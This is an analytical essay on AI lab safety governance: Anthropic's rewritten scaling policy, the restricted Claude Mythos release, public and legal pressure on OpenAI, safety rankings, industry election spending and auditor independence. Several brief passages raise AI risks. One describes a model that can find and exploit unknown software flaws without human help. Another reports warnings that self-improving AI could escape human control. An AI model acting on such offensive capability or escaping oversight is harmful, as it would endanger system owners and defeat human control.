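The old promise was also weaker than it sounded. Under a footnote, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. It would then have acknowledged the overall danger and urged the American government to act. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces this exception to 2023, when it covered only an "extreme emergency". Anthropic broadened it in the second version of the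 policy. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless, whereas since the 2026 change it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. One was that its tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But longer laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Another reason was that the American government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. A third was that no company could put some of the safeguards in place alone. The research organisation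 RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's main argument in the policy is the collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that the company's statement to Business Insider also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

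A lab with no rivals would also struggle with ambiguous tests and impossible security standards, but it could wait for a laboratory study to finish without being overtaken. A lab with rivals risks falling behind while it waits, so competition probably did more to end the promise than the list of reasons suggests. However, Anthropic gave up a promise about the future and did not weaken any protection then in use. It also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while reckless rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen, so the expectation of pressure was enough to end the promise.

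Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had pushed for it for about a year, mainly to correct design flaws. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher danger thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down, at great cost and, he thought, with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", but he does not think this led the company to make any unreasonable decisions.

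This is unusually direct support for Olah's claim that incentives act on sincere people. Incentives could easily have influenced Anthropic's judgments about its models. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The decision may well have been correct, but the people making it worked for a company that would have had to meet new requirements if they had decided otherwise.

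Karnofsky expects the new policy to produce more honest assessments, because a frank answer will no longer trigger a pause. That is plausible, and Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that only its staff use. But Anthropic could also have let someone else make the assessment. The new policy provides for outside review of some reports, and an April update let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request one and approve the reviewers. A reviewer can criticise Anthropic's reasoning in public but cannot order it to wait.

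### Whether the labs want a careful race

Karnofsky disagrees with the usual description of the problem, in which all labs would prefer a careful race, as both do in the invented example. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. Suppose B is behind and would win only 20% of the time if both labs took care, but half the time if both cut corners. A careful race is then worth 20 to B and a careless one 30, so B would refuse an agreement that A would gladly sign. If enough labs are in B's position, better communication will not solve the problem, and somebody will have to compel them to take care.

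Karnofsky comes close to this conclusion. He does not expect any frontier lab to pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and he agrees with the statement "We can't leave this up to the companies". Williams and Freund say that Anthropic should, by its own logic, campaign harder for strong regulation than it had by then. Anthropic's June proposal to let the government block dangerous releases partly answered their criticism.

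Many people had taken the old promise more literally than its footnote justified. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom, although he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression. A third commenter complained that hardly anyone had mentioned financial interests, including Karnofsky's own through his wife, Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president.

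Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and the organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic unsafe cited the change. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, were critical at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept. After a broken promise, outsiders will put less trust in later ones, including the conditional promises in the new policy, which only work if rivals believe them.

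### Escape clauses at other labs

Other labs had put similar conditions in writing before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted its measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Under its framework of the same month, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model may not meet that test if a rival has already released one that can do the same harm.

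Such clauses were part of the idea from the start. METR suggested in 2023 that a company might keep going if others' recklessness posed an unacceptable risk and the company had tried everything else. But it should then tell its employees, board and the authorities plainly that its own work was no longer safe. An executive would find that painful to announce, which gives the company a reason to avoid needing the clause.

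Each clause is defensible by itself, since a safeguard achieves less if the same danger is available elsewhere. Together, the clauses let the least careful lab lower everyone's standards. If one company releases a dangerous model without protections, three others can cite it as a reason to relax, and each one that does gives the rest another reason. Anthropic's policy also contains a clause that could raise standards. If a competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do so, though it says it will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

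### How companies kept their 2023 promises

Safety frameworks mostly cover future dangers, so they provide little evidence of whether companies keep promises that are already due. The eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023 are a better test. The companies promised to make sure their products were safe before release, to secure their systems and to earn the public's trust. These commitments were to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

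In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed scoring scheme based on the commitments to grade what 16 companies had disclosed, including Apple, which signed in 2024. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that someone would have to steal to copy it. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

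These figures measure disclosure, so a company that has excellent security but says nothing about it scores the same as a company with no security. Companies have some good reasons to keep quiet about security. But if outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its promises, they can't hold it to them, and a company under pressure to save money will notice that nobody is checking.

The study is weaker evidence about competition. If the race were the main reason for broken promises, the leading labs should have done worst, yet OpenAI, which was competing as hard as anyone, did best. Leading labs attract more journalists and researchers, and they have more staff to write safety documents. The first seven signatories also made many of their promises only for models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, so a company with weaker models had little to do to keep them. Vague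 promises and weak scrutiny seem to have contributed at least as much to the low scores as the race did.

### Claude Mythos and costly restraint

Labs sometimes put money and effort into safety despite competition. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. The protections included filters that check what users ask and what Claude answers. These sometimes block harmless requests and annoy customers, but Anthropic could introduce them without taking its models off the market. Karnofsky, who is otherwise critical of the old policy, believes the company would not have achieved this level of protection without a policy very much like it.

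The best example of a lab holding back a product came in April 2026, when Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public and gave access to a small number of partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Criminals could use that ability to break into systems, but software companies could also use it to fix the flaws first. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported the company's warning that a wider release might lead to cyberattacks before software makers had tested their defences against the model.

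The framework Anthropic had just rewritten did not require this. Anthropic says so in a footnote, and its February policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks. The company therefore made its most expensive safety decision of the spring voluntarily. That supports people who trust the judgment of a lab's leaders more than its rules, but those leaders could also have decided the other way without breaking any promise.

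An early version of Mythos went into wide use inside Anthropic on 24 February, the day the new policy took effect. There is little reason to think the company dropped its promise in order to use the model, though the timing looks suspicious. Karnofsky had wanted the change for a year, and Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk from Mythos was still low. For the first time, it also held a model back for a 24-hour review before letting staff use it widely, though a day is a short time to examine a model it expected to be much more capable than its predecessors.

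### Whether commercial motives explain the Mythos decision

The restriction had commercial advantages. News that the model was too dangerous to sell was very good advertising for it. The launch partners listed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. They are among the most valuable customers an AI company could have, and several of them supply or invest in Anthropic. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, then charged $25 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6.

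Anthropic also had legal and political reasons for caution. If criminals had used Claude to shut down a hospital, the company might have faced lawsuits, angry customers and a government ready to intervene. And if it was short of computing capacity, it would have lost less revenue by serving only a few partners at a high price than one would expect from the size of the wider market.

These motives explain the choice of partners and the publicity better than they explain why Anthropic turned everyone else away. It could have sold the model to the public as well as to those partners, and it gave up that revenue while OpenAI and Google were competing for the same customers. Independent observers also thought the danger was real. Willison (2026), a software developer, titled his assessment *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.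 Anthropic probably had both commercial and safety motives. No one can show that safety was irrelevant, or that Anthropic would have done the same if the restriction had been bad for business.

Another explanation, based on the race model, is that Anthropic could wait because it was ahead. Anthropic describes a "striking leap" in the new model's abilities over its own previous best. A lab with a lead like that can be more cautious without falling behind, and in the race model the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. Anthropic was in a similar position in 2022, when it held back the first Claude before ChatGPT had come out. The quarrel with the Pentagon is different, because losing a customer did not delay Anthropic's next model.

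The restraint also did not last long. Anthropic said at launch, in a statement Willison quotes, that it did not plan a general release of Mythos Preview but hoped eventually to make models of that class available at scale. According to mythos.one, a guide to the models, Anthropic released Mythos Preview's successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June, two months after it announced the restriction. Fable 5 passed high-risk requests to an older, less capable model, and Anthropic kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for trusted partners.

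The two-month pause gave defenders time to repair some of the flaws Mythos had found, and the later safeguards kept part of the restriction in place. But Anthropic had a lead when it paused, so we can't tell from this whether it would hold back a model while a rival was already selling one just as dangerous. Its current policy would not require it to.

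## Whether public pressure has changed company conduct

Nobody outside Anthropic can be sure why it held back Mythos, and it is just as hard to know why other companies change course after outside criticism. The company may have already planned the change, or a court or its own staff may have pushed harder than the critics did. Accounts from those involved may not settle the question, because critics like to claim credit and companies like to say they would have done the right thing anyway.

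Four questions help to judge whether public pressure changed a company's conduct. Did the change follow the pressure, and how soon? Did the company give the pressure as its reason? Did the company have to give up money, speed or control? Did the change last after press coverage ended? No single answer is conclusive, since a company may credit its critics for a change its lawyers had already advised. But if a company makes such a concession within days, says pressure was the reason, and keeps to it years later, pressure is the most likely explanation.

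### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign and believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

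Kelsey Piper reported the practice in Vox on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known what was happening and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity. On 23 May the company dropped the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork and released former employees from it, except where both sides had agreed not to criticize each other.

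OpenAI made the change within a week and apologised for not having made it sooner. No regulator had acted. Whistleblowers did complain to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which forbids companies to stop staff from reporting wrongdoing to it, but their complaint became public only in July. OpenAI's lawyers may have anticipated such a complaint, so the law may have helped a little. The concession cost almost no money, because the company had never used the clause, but it gave up a good deal of control over what well-informed people could say. The change also seems to have lasted. In April 2025 twelve former employees filed a court brief against OpenAI's restructuring plans, which would have been risky under the old agreements.

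Critics had an unusual advantage here. Current employees held equity too, so the story gave them a personal financial reason to be angry, which complaints about a safety test rarely do. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, had resigned only days earlier, and the company needed to avoid losing many more people.

A reporter's questions about one lab soon led a second, Anthropic, to make a concession. In July 2024, after questions on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that some of the company's agreements had contained similar promises. He regretted that some had been unclear, and said Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a critic's reply that the talk of unclear wording was "a straightforward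 lie", because former employees remember the clauses as explicit.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a business that could take investors' money but capped their returns, and the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. In December 2024 the company proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would get shares and spend the proceeds on charity.

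Opposition started before the plan was official. Public Citizen, a consumer group, first asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to look into OpenAI's nonprofit status in January 2024. More than 50 Californian charities and labour groups later urged him to protect the nonprofit's assets and move them to a charity truly independent of the company. In April 2025 former employees and scholars, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, to stop the conversion. Some opponents were competitors. Meta wrote to Bonta against the plan, and Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had since started xAI, sued.

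Unlike the critics, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could go to court to protect a charity's assets. OpenAI had its headquarters in California and was incorporated in Delaware. A deadline also strengthened their position. SoftBank, OpenAI's largest new investor, could cut its investment by at least $10 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of 2025, so a lawsuit might have been very expensive for OpenAI even if it eventually won.

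On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general, so it credited both critics and officials.

The final terms came on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. It holds about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. One of the foundation's committees can halt the release of a model. OpenAI also promised Jennings advance notice of major governance changes and promised Bonta that it would stay in California.

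Critics failed to win several of their demands. The cap on investors' returns is gone, and most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people run the business and are supposed to check it. OpenAI gave way on the demands that the attorneys general took up and mostly kept its position on the others. This is the best evidence that OpenAI made concessions mainly because of legal power. If publicity had been enough, the loudest demands should have succeeded whether or not an official adopted them.

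The critics still mattered because they had raised the issue before either official announced a review, and the former employees knew how the old structure was meant to work. Without them, an attorney general with many other cases might not have pursued this one. The concession was substantial, because a nonprofit kept formal control of a company worth about $500 billion. It is uncertain whether the concession will last. The terms are a little over a year old, and OpenAI's board lost its one serious power struggle in 2023, when it had even more formal power.

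### Grading the labs

The Future of Life Institute has tried a gentler kind of pressure by ranking the companies publicly. When the first AI Safety Index came out in December 2024, Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said its purpose was "not to shame anybody". He hoped executives would respond to the grades as universities respond to league tables, by trying to move up even if they dislike being ranked.

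A panel of academics and governance experts assigns the grades. For the December 2025 edition, the panel read public documents, along with survey answers from five of the eight companies (Fortune, 2025). The newest edition, from July 2026, grades nine companies in six categories (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*). The panel looks at how a company assesses risks, what harm its products already do, how good its safety framework is, how it governs itself, how much it tells outsiders, and "existential safety", which means its plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's.

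eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where a C is worth 2. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The article warns that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

Some companies' safety grades have risen since 2024. That year, Anthropic got a C and the five other companies got a D+ or worse, with Meta failing, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Meta has since climbed to fourth place. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it runs a wider range of tests and works with more outside testers.

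But xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the seven months before July 2026, although it faced the same publicity as Meta. The leading companies also retreated from the promises that would have restricted them most. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development and had gradually reversed their bans on military uses. Every company got a D or an F in December 2025 on existential safety, the area where Tegmark most wants improvement.

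It is therefore hard to attribute changes in company conduct to the index. None of the graded companies seems to have credited it with a change. Their scores could have risen because California's SB 53 now requires large labs to publish some of the documents that the panel reads, and European rules have encouraged disclosure too. A company can also improve its grade by describing what it already does. The set of graded companies has changed from year to year, so a company's rank can change even if its conduct doesn't. The grades are useful to reporters and worried customers who want to compare companies, but so far there is little sign that a lab has given up anything valuable to get a better one.

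### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised and published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Tegmark signed it four months after his institute had ranked Anthropic first, with a C+. The two judgements are consistent, because a company can rank first even if no company is safe.

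Its signatories rarely agree about AI. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Nate Soares, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless development stops, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build it as fast as possible. Rumman Chowdhury, who had called the labs' interest in religion a distraction, also signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November (*AISN #86*). Most signatories are academics with nothing obvious to gain, though a few have ties to a competitor. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised it.

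The Center accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center's supporting charges that Anthropic promotes self-improvement to investors as an advantage, dropped its commitment to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. Hendrycks described the danger as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

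Anthropic's documents largely support the first two charges, although the old commitment to pause had an escape clause. The charge about lobbying is harder to judge. In 2024 Anthropic asked for large changes to SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state act against a careless lab before any disaster. It wanted that power removed, along with a proposed new agency. After legislators accepted many of its requests, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Critics say Anthropic was trying to gut the bill, while defenders say the strong version could not pass and Anthropic wanted a weaker one that might. The critic whose charges were relayed on the Effective Altruism Forum also accuses Jack Clark of falsely claiming that New York's RAISE Act would hurt small companies.

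Anthropic has asked for more regulation. It endorsed SB 53 in 2025, but noted that the law would formalise what it and many other labs already did, so supporting it required little change. In 2026 it began urging states to go further. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, told WIRED that "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems. Years of criticism may have contributed to this shift, but Fernandez attributed it to the models' growing ability.

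Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement point by point. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson defended the company in general terms, saying it had sought to start a race to the top on safety and remained true to its vision. That doesn't explain why a company that wants rivals to copy its promises withdrew one of the most important ones.

The share sale went ahead on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion, the most any company has raised in its first offering. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters that day. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion when trading closed, and by 28 November its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion. The fall can't be credited to the statement, because buyers could already read it when they bid the price up. Scherer (2026) recounts in *Block the IPO* that Mark Levine, New York City's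 comptroller, had asked Anthropic in October to pause the sale because the company itself had said that AI might be advancing faster than society could control it. Levine had no authority over the offering, and his request also failed to stop it.

If the statement has any effect, it will probably show first in hiring. Anthropic drew most of its early staff from people worried about AI, some of the best-known of whom now regard it as an opponent. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the lab most likely "to get everyone killed". But the signatories asked the public to reject the company's ambitions without naming a specific action it should take, whereas Piper's readers knew which clause OpenAI had to delete.

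### Campaign money and the midterms

Critics who want a law have to persuade legislators, and in 2026 people from the AI industry spent heavily to influence who those legislators would be. The money went through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with a candidate. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) reports total spending of $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

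The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws. It started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among the biggest donors.

Public First, which campaigns for stronger safeguards, is closer to the outside critics in its aims but has industry funding. Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. The condition has limited effect, because money for a group's other work frees its remaining donations for campaigns. In one reporting period, the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to one of the network's super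 PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The Guardrails Alliance, a tech workers' group without a lab's backing, had less than $400,000 in the bank in July.

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Fortune (2026) put total support from pro-safety groups at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and then pledged to pursue the same AI agenda. So the industry's spending may have helped defeat a legislator without weakening support for the policy the industry opposed. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes an observer who found it remarkable that Leading the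 Future did not celebrate the result.

Win rates are a poor guide to what the rest of the money achieved, because backing a certain winner may earn a donor some gratitude but doesn't change who sits in Congress. When CNBC counted, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries and one had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and all but Bores had won. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* explains that Leading the Future tended to choose people who were going to win anyway, while Public First gave up some easy victories to spend where it might change the result.

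Both networks mostly stayed out of close general election races, which had received only 5% of their direct spending by late October, according to Sledge. Leading the Future's main exception was the South Carolina Senate race, where groups linked to it spent $4.8 million, by Stan's figures, on the Republican Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side with crypto and AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. But most of the money in those races came from the crypto industry, including more than $64 million in Ohio.

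Public First did better in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against the Republican congressman Gabe Evans and the Democrat Manny Rutinel unseated him. The result is weak evidence about AI's role, though, because Democrats did well almost everywhere and most Republicans backed by either network lost, whatever their views on regulation. Even so, the industry did not get the frightened Congress that its largest network had tried to create. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

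Voters had a more direct effect when the question was on the ballot, because the vote decided the matter without any lab's agreement. On the same night, they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state measures.

### The fight over state laws

Leading the Future's main aim, a national rule that overrides state ones, had already failed once in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Child-safety groups, state officials of both parties and many others had campaigned against the ban. Public opinion was on their side. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* cites a survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy.

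That was a clear success for outside pressure, but the dispute continued. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state's law alone, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month. The order can still discourage legislators elsewhere, who may not want to spend a year on a bill and several more defending it.

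The White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia instead made an issue of AI companies' campaign money and won his race for the state Senate in June. He says he will continue to work on AI policy. One race is weak evidence, but together with Lasher's victory it suggests that politicians could oppose the industry without ending their careers.

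### OpenAI's subpoenas

Companies can also use legal power against their critics. In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to at least seven nonprofits that had questioned its conduct. The recipients included the Future of Life Institute; the San Francisco Foundation, which had helped lead the Californian coalition; and two much smaller groups, Encode and The Midas Project.

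Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy came to his door while he was having dinner with his wife and served him a subpoena for his private messages about SB 53, which Encode had supported. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know about every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring.

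Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are normal in a lawsuit. He argued that Musk was trying to stop the restructuring for his own benefit and that several organisations had quickly joined the opposition. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's request to block the change, so OpenAI wanted to find out who was paying for the campaign and whether Musk was coordinating it.

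OpenAI's question about money was fair, because Musk owned a competitor and had given millions to the Future of Life Institute years earlier. Encode and The Midas Project both said he did not fund them. But OpenAI could have asked about funding without requesting a list of press contacts or messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, then the company's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

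Neither group stopped criticising OpenAI, and Johnston later signed the statement against Anthropic too. The subpoenas were still a burden, because a nonprofit with a handful of staff has to take time away from its work to respond, while OpenAI can easily afford lawyers. Johnston also said that insurers had refused to cover his group because of the dispute. Other small organisations may have noticed and decided not to publish criticism, which would leave no record.

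### Where a voice was enough

Publicity alone seems to have been enough only in the case of the exit agreements, where the demand was precise, meeting it cost little money, and OpenAI's own employees wanted the same thing. Critics who asked for control over the company itself needed two attorneys general who could go to court. Opponents of the ban on state laws won through senators' votes, and opponents of data centres won through their own votes.

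Nobody had comparable power to act on the safety index or the statement against Anthropic, and neither has yet led to a change that required a sacrifice from a company and that anyone can trace to it. The statement is less than three weeks old, so it could still deter recruits from joining Anthropic or provide evidence for a hearing in the new Congress. The index has come out in several editions over about two years, and the leading labs have loosened their most demanding promises in that time.

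## Whether overseers can stay independent of those they oversee

Kelsey Piper could embarrass OpenAI into changing its exit agreements because she had the company's own documents. But labs keep most of the evidence about how safely they work private, and outsiders can examine it only if the lab invites them or the law requires it to give them access. Anyone who depends on the lab for access, money or future work has a reason to judge it kindly. Overseers who do so end up serving the companies they oversee, a problem known as capture.

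### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on this problem comes from pollution auditing, not AI. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked for two years with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test whether auditors would report more honestly if factories no longer hired them.

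Since 1996 the state has required its most polluting plants to submit an audit every year. The plant picks and pays the auditor, who visits three times, measures the pollution in the plant's air and waste water, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors need a new certificate every two years, can audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and can lose the certificate for filing a false report. A plant that submits no audit can lose its water and electricity. But plants were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile mill, the most common kind of plant in the study. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

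The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random to follow new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

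Under the usual arrangement, 29% of audit readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The gap was widest for particulates, the fine dust that damages lungs. In a summary of the study, Duflo and colleagues report that auditors hired by the plants found 7% of them over the limit when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look more believable than a spotless result.

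Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Their owners had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Olah made a similar point about AI labs, saying that good intentions do not free the people in them from their incentives. The audit result is more hopeful, since it suggests that changing the incentives can change how the same people behave.

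The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment cannot show which of them produced the results. Duflo and her co-authors think the rules depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. Repeat measurements would achieve little if a reputation for leniency still helped auditors win contracts. And a randomly assigned auditor that was badly paid could not afford to take the samples.

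### What carries over to AI

An audit firm that an AI lab picks and pays has the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat. The same conflict arises in many other markets. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. One agency charged the companies and the other charged investors, and their ratings differed more when the agency that charged the companies had more business at stake.

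Measurement is harder in AI. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and a second team with the same instruments could check a reading days later. There is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is. Two competent, honest evaluators can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons and reach different answers, so a regulator could not easily pay them by accuracy. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A second team could still check many plain facts, such as whether a lab ran the tests it described, whether a safety filter was switched on, and whether an employee's objection reached the board.

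The researchers also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms to match. The United States has about five frontier labs, and not many more organisations could assess one properly. Evaluators could still be assigned at random, but if there were only four, each lab would soon know all of them well.

Labs also have secrets that a textile mill lacks. A lab can reasonably refuse an auditor who works for a rival or who couldn't protect a model from theft. Random assignment would therefore need a list of approved auditors and a way for a lab to object to one of them for a stated reason.

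The biggest difference is that an honest report on an AI lab may inform the public without obliging the lab to do anything. Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant down, and the plants cleaned up because they expected it to act on reports it could believe.

### Six conditions of independence

The experiment bears directly on who selects an overseer, who pays it, and what happens after a bad finding. Because AI labs keep so much confidential, it also matters who sets the scope of their oversight, how much access the overseer gets, and who may publish the results.

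A lab can end up with a lenient auditor without looking for one. Suppose three firms offer to do the work and one has a reputation for being constructive. The lab's managers may sincerely prefer that firm because it is easier to work with. The other two will notice why they lost, which gives them a reason to be more lenient.

Payment is less dangerous to an overseer's independence if the company that pays can't withhold the fee or end the contract. Other business with the same company can threaten independence as much as the fee. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron, an American energy company, and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts.

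Even an honest auditor can miss important problems if the audit's scope is too narrow. If a lab asks only whether its public chatbot refuses dangerous requests, the auditor will never learn that staff are using a stronger model without the same safeguards.

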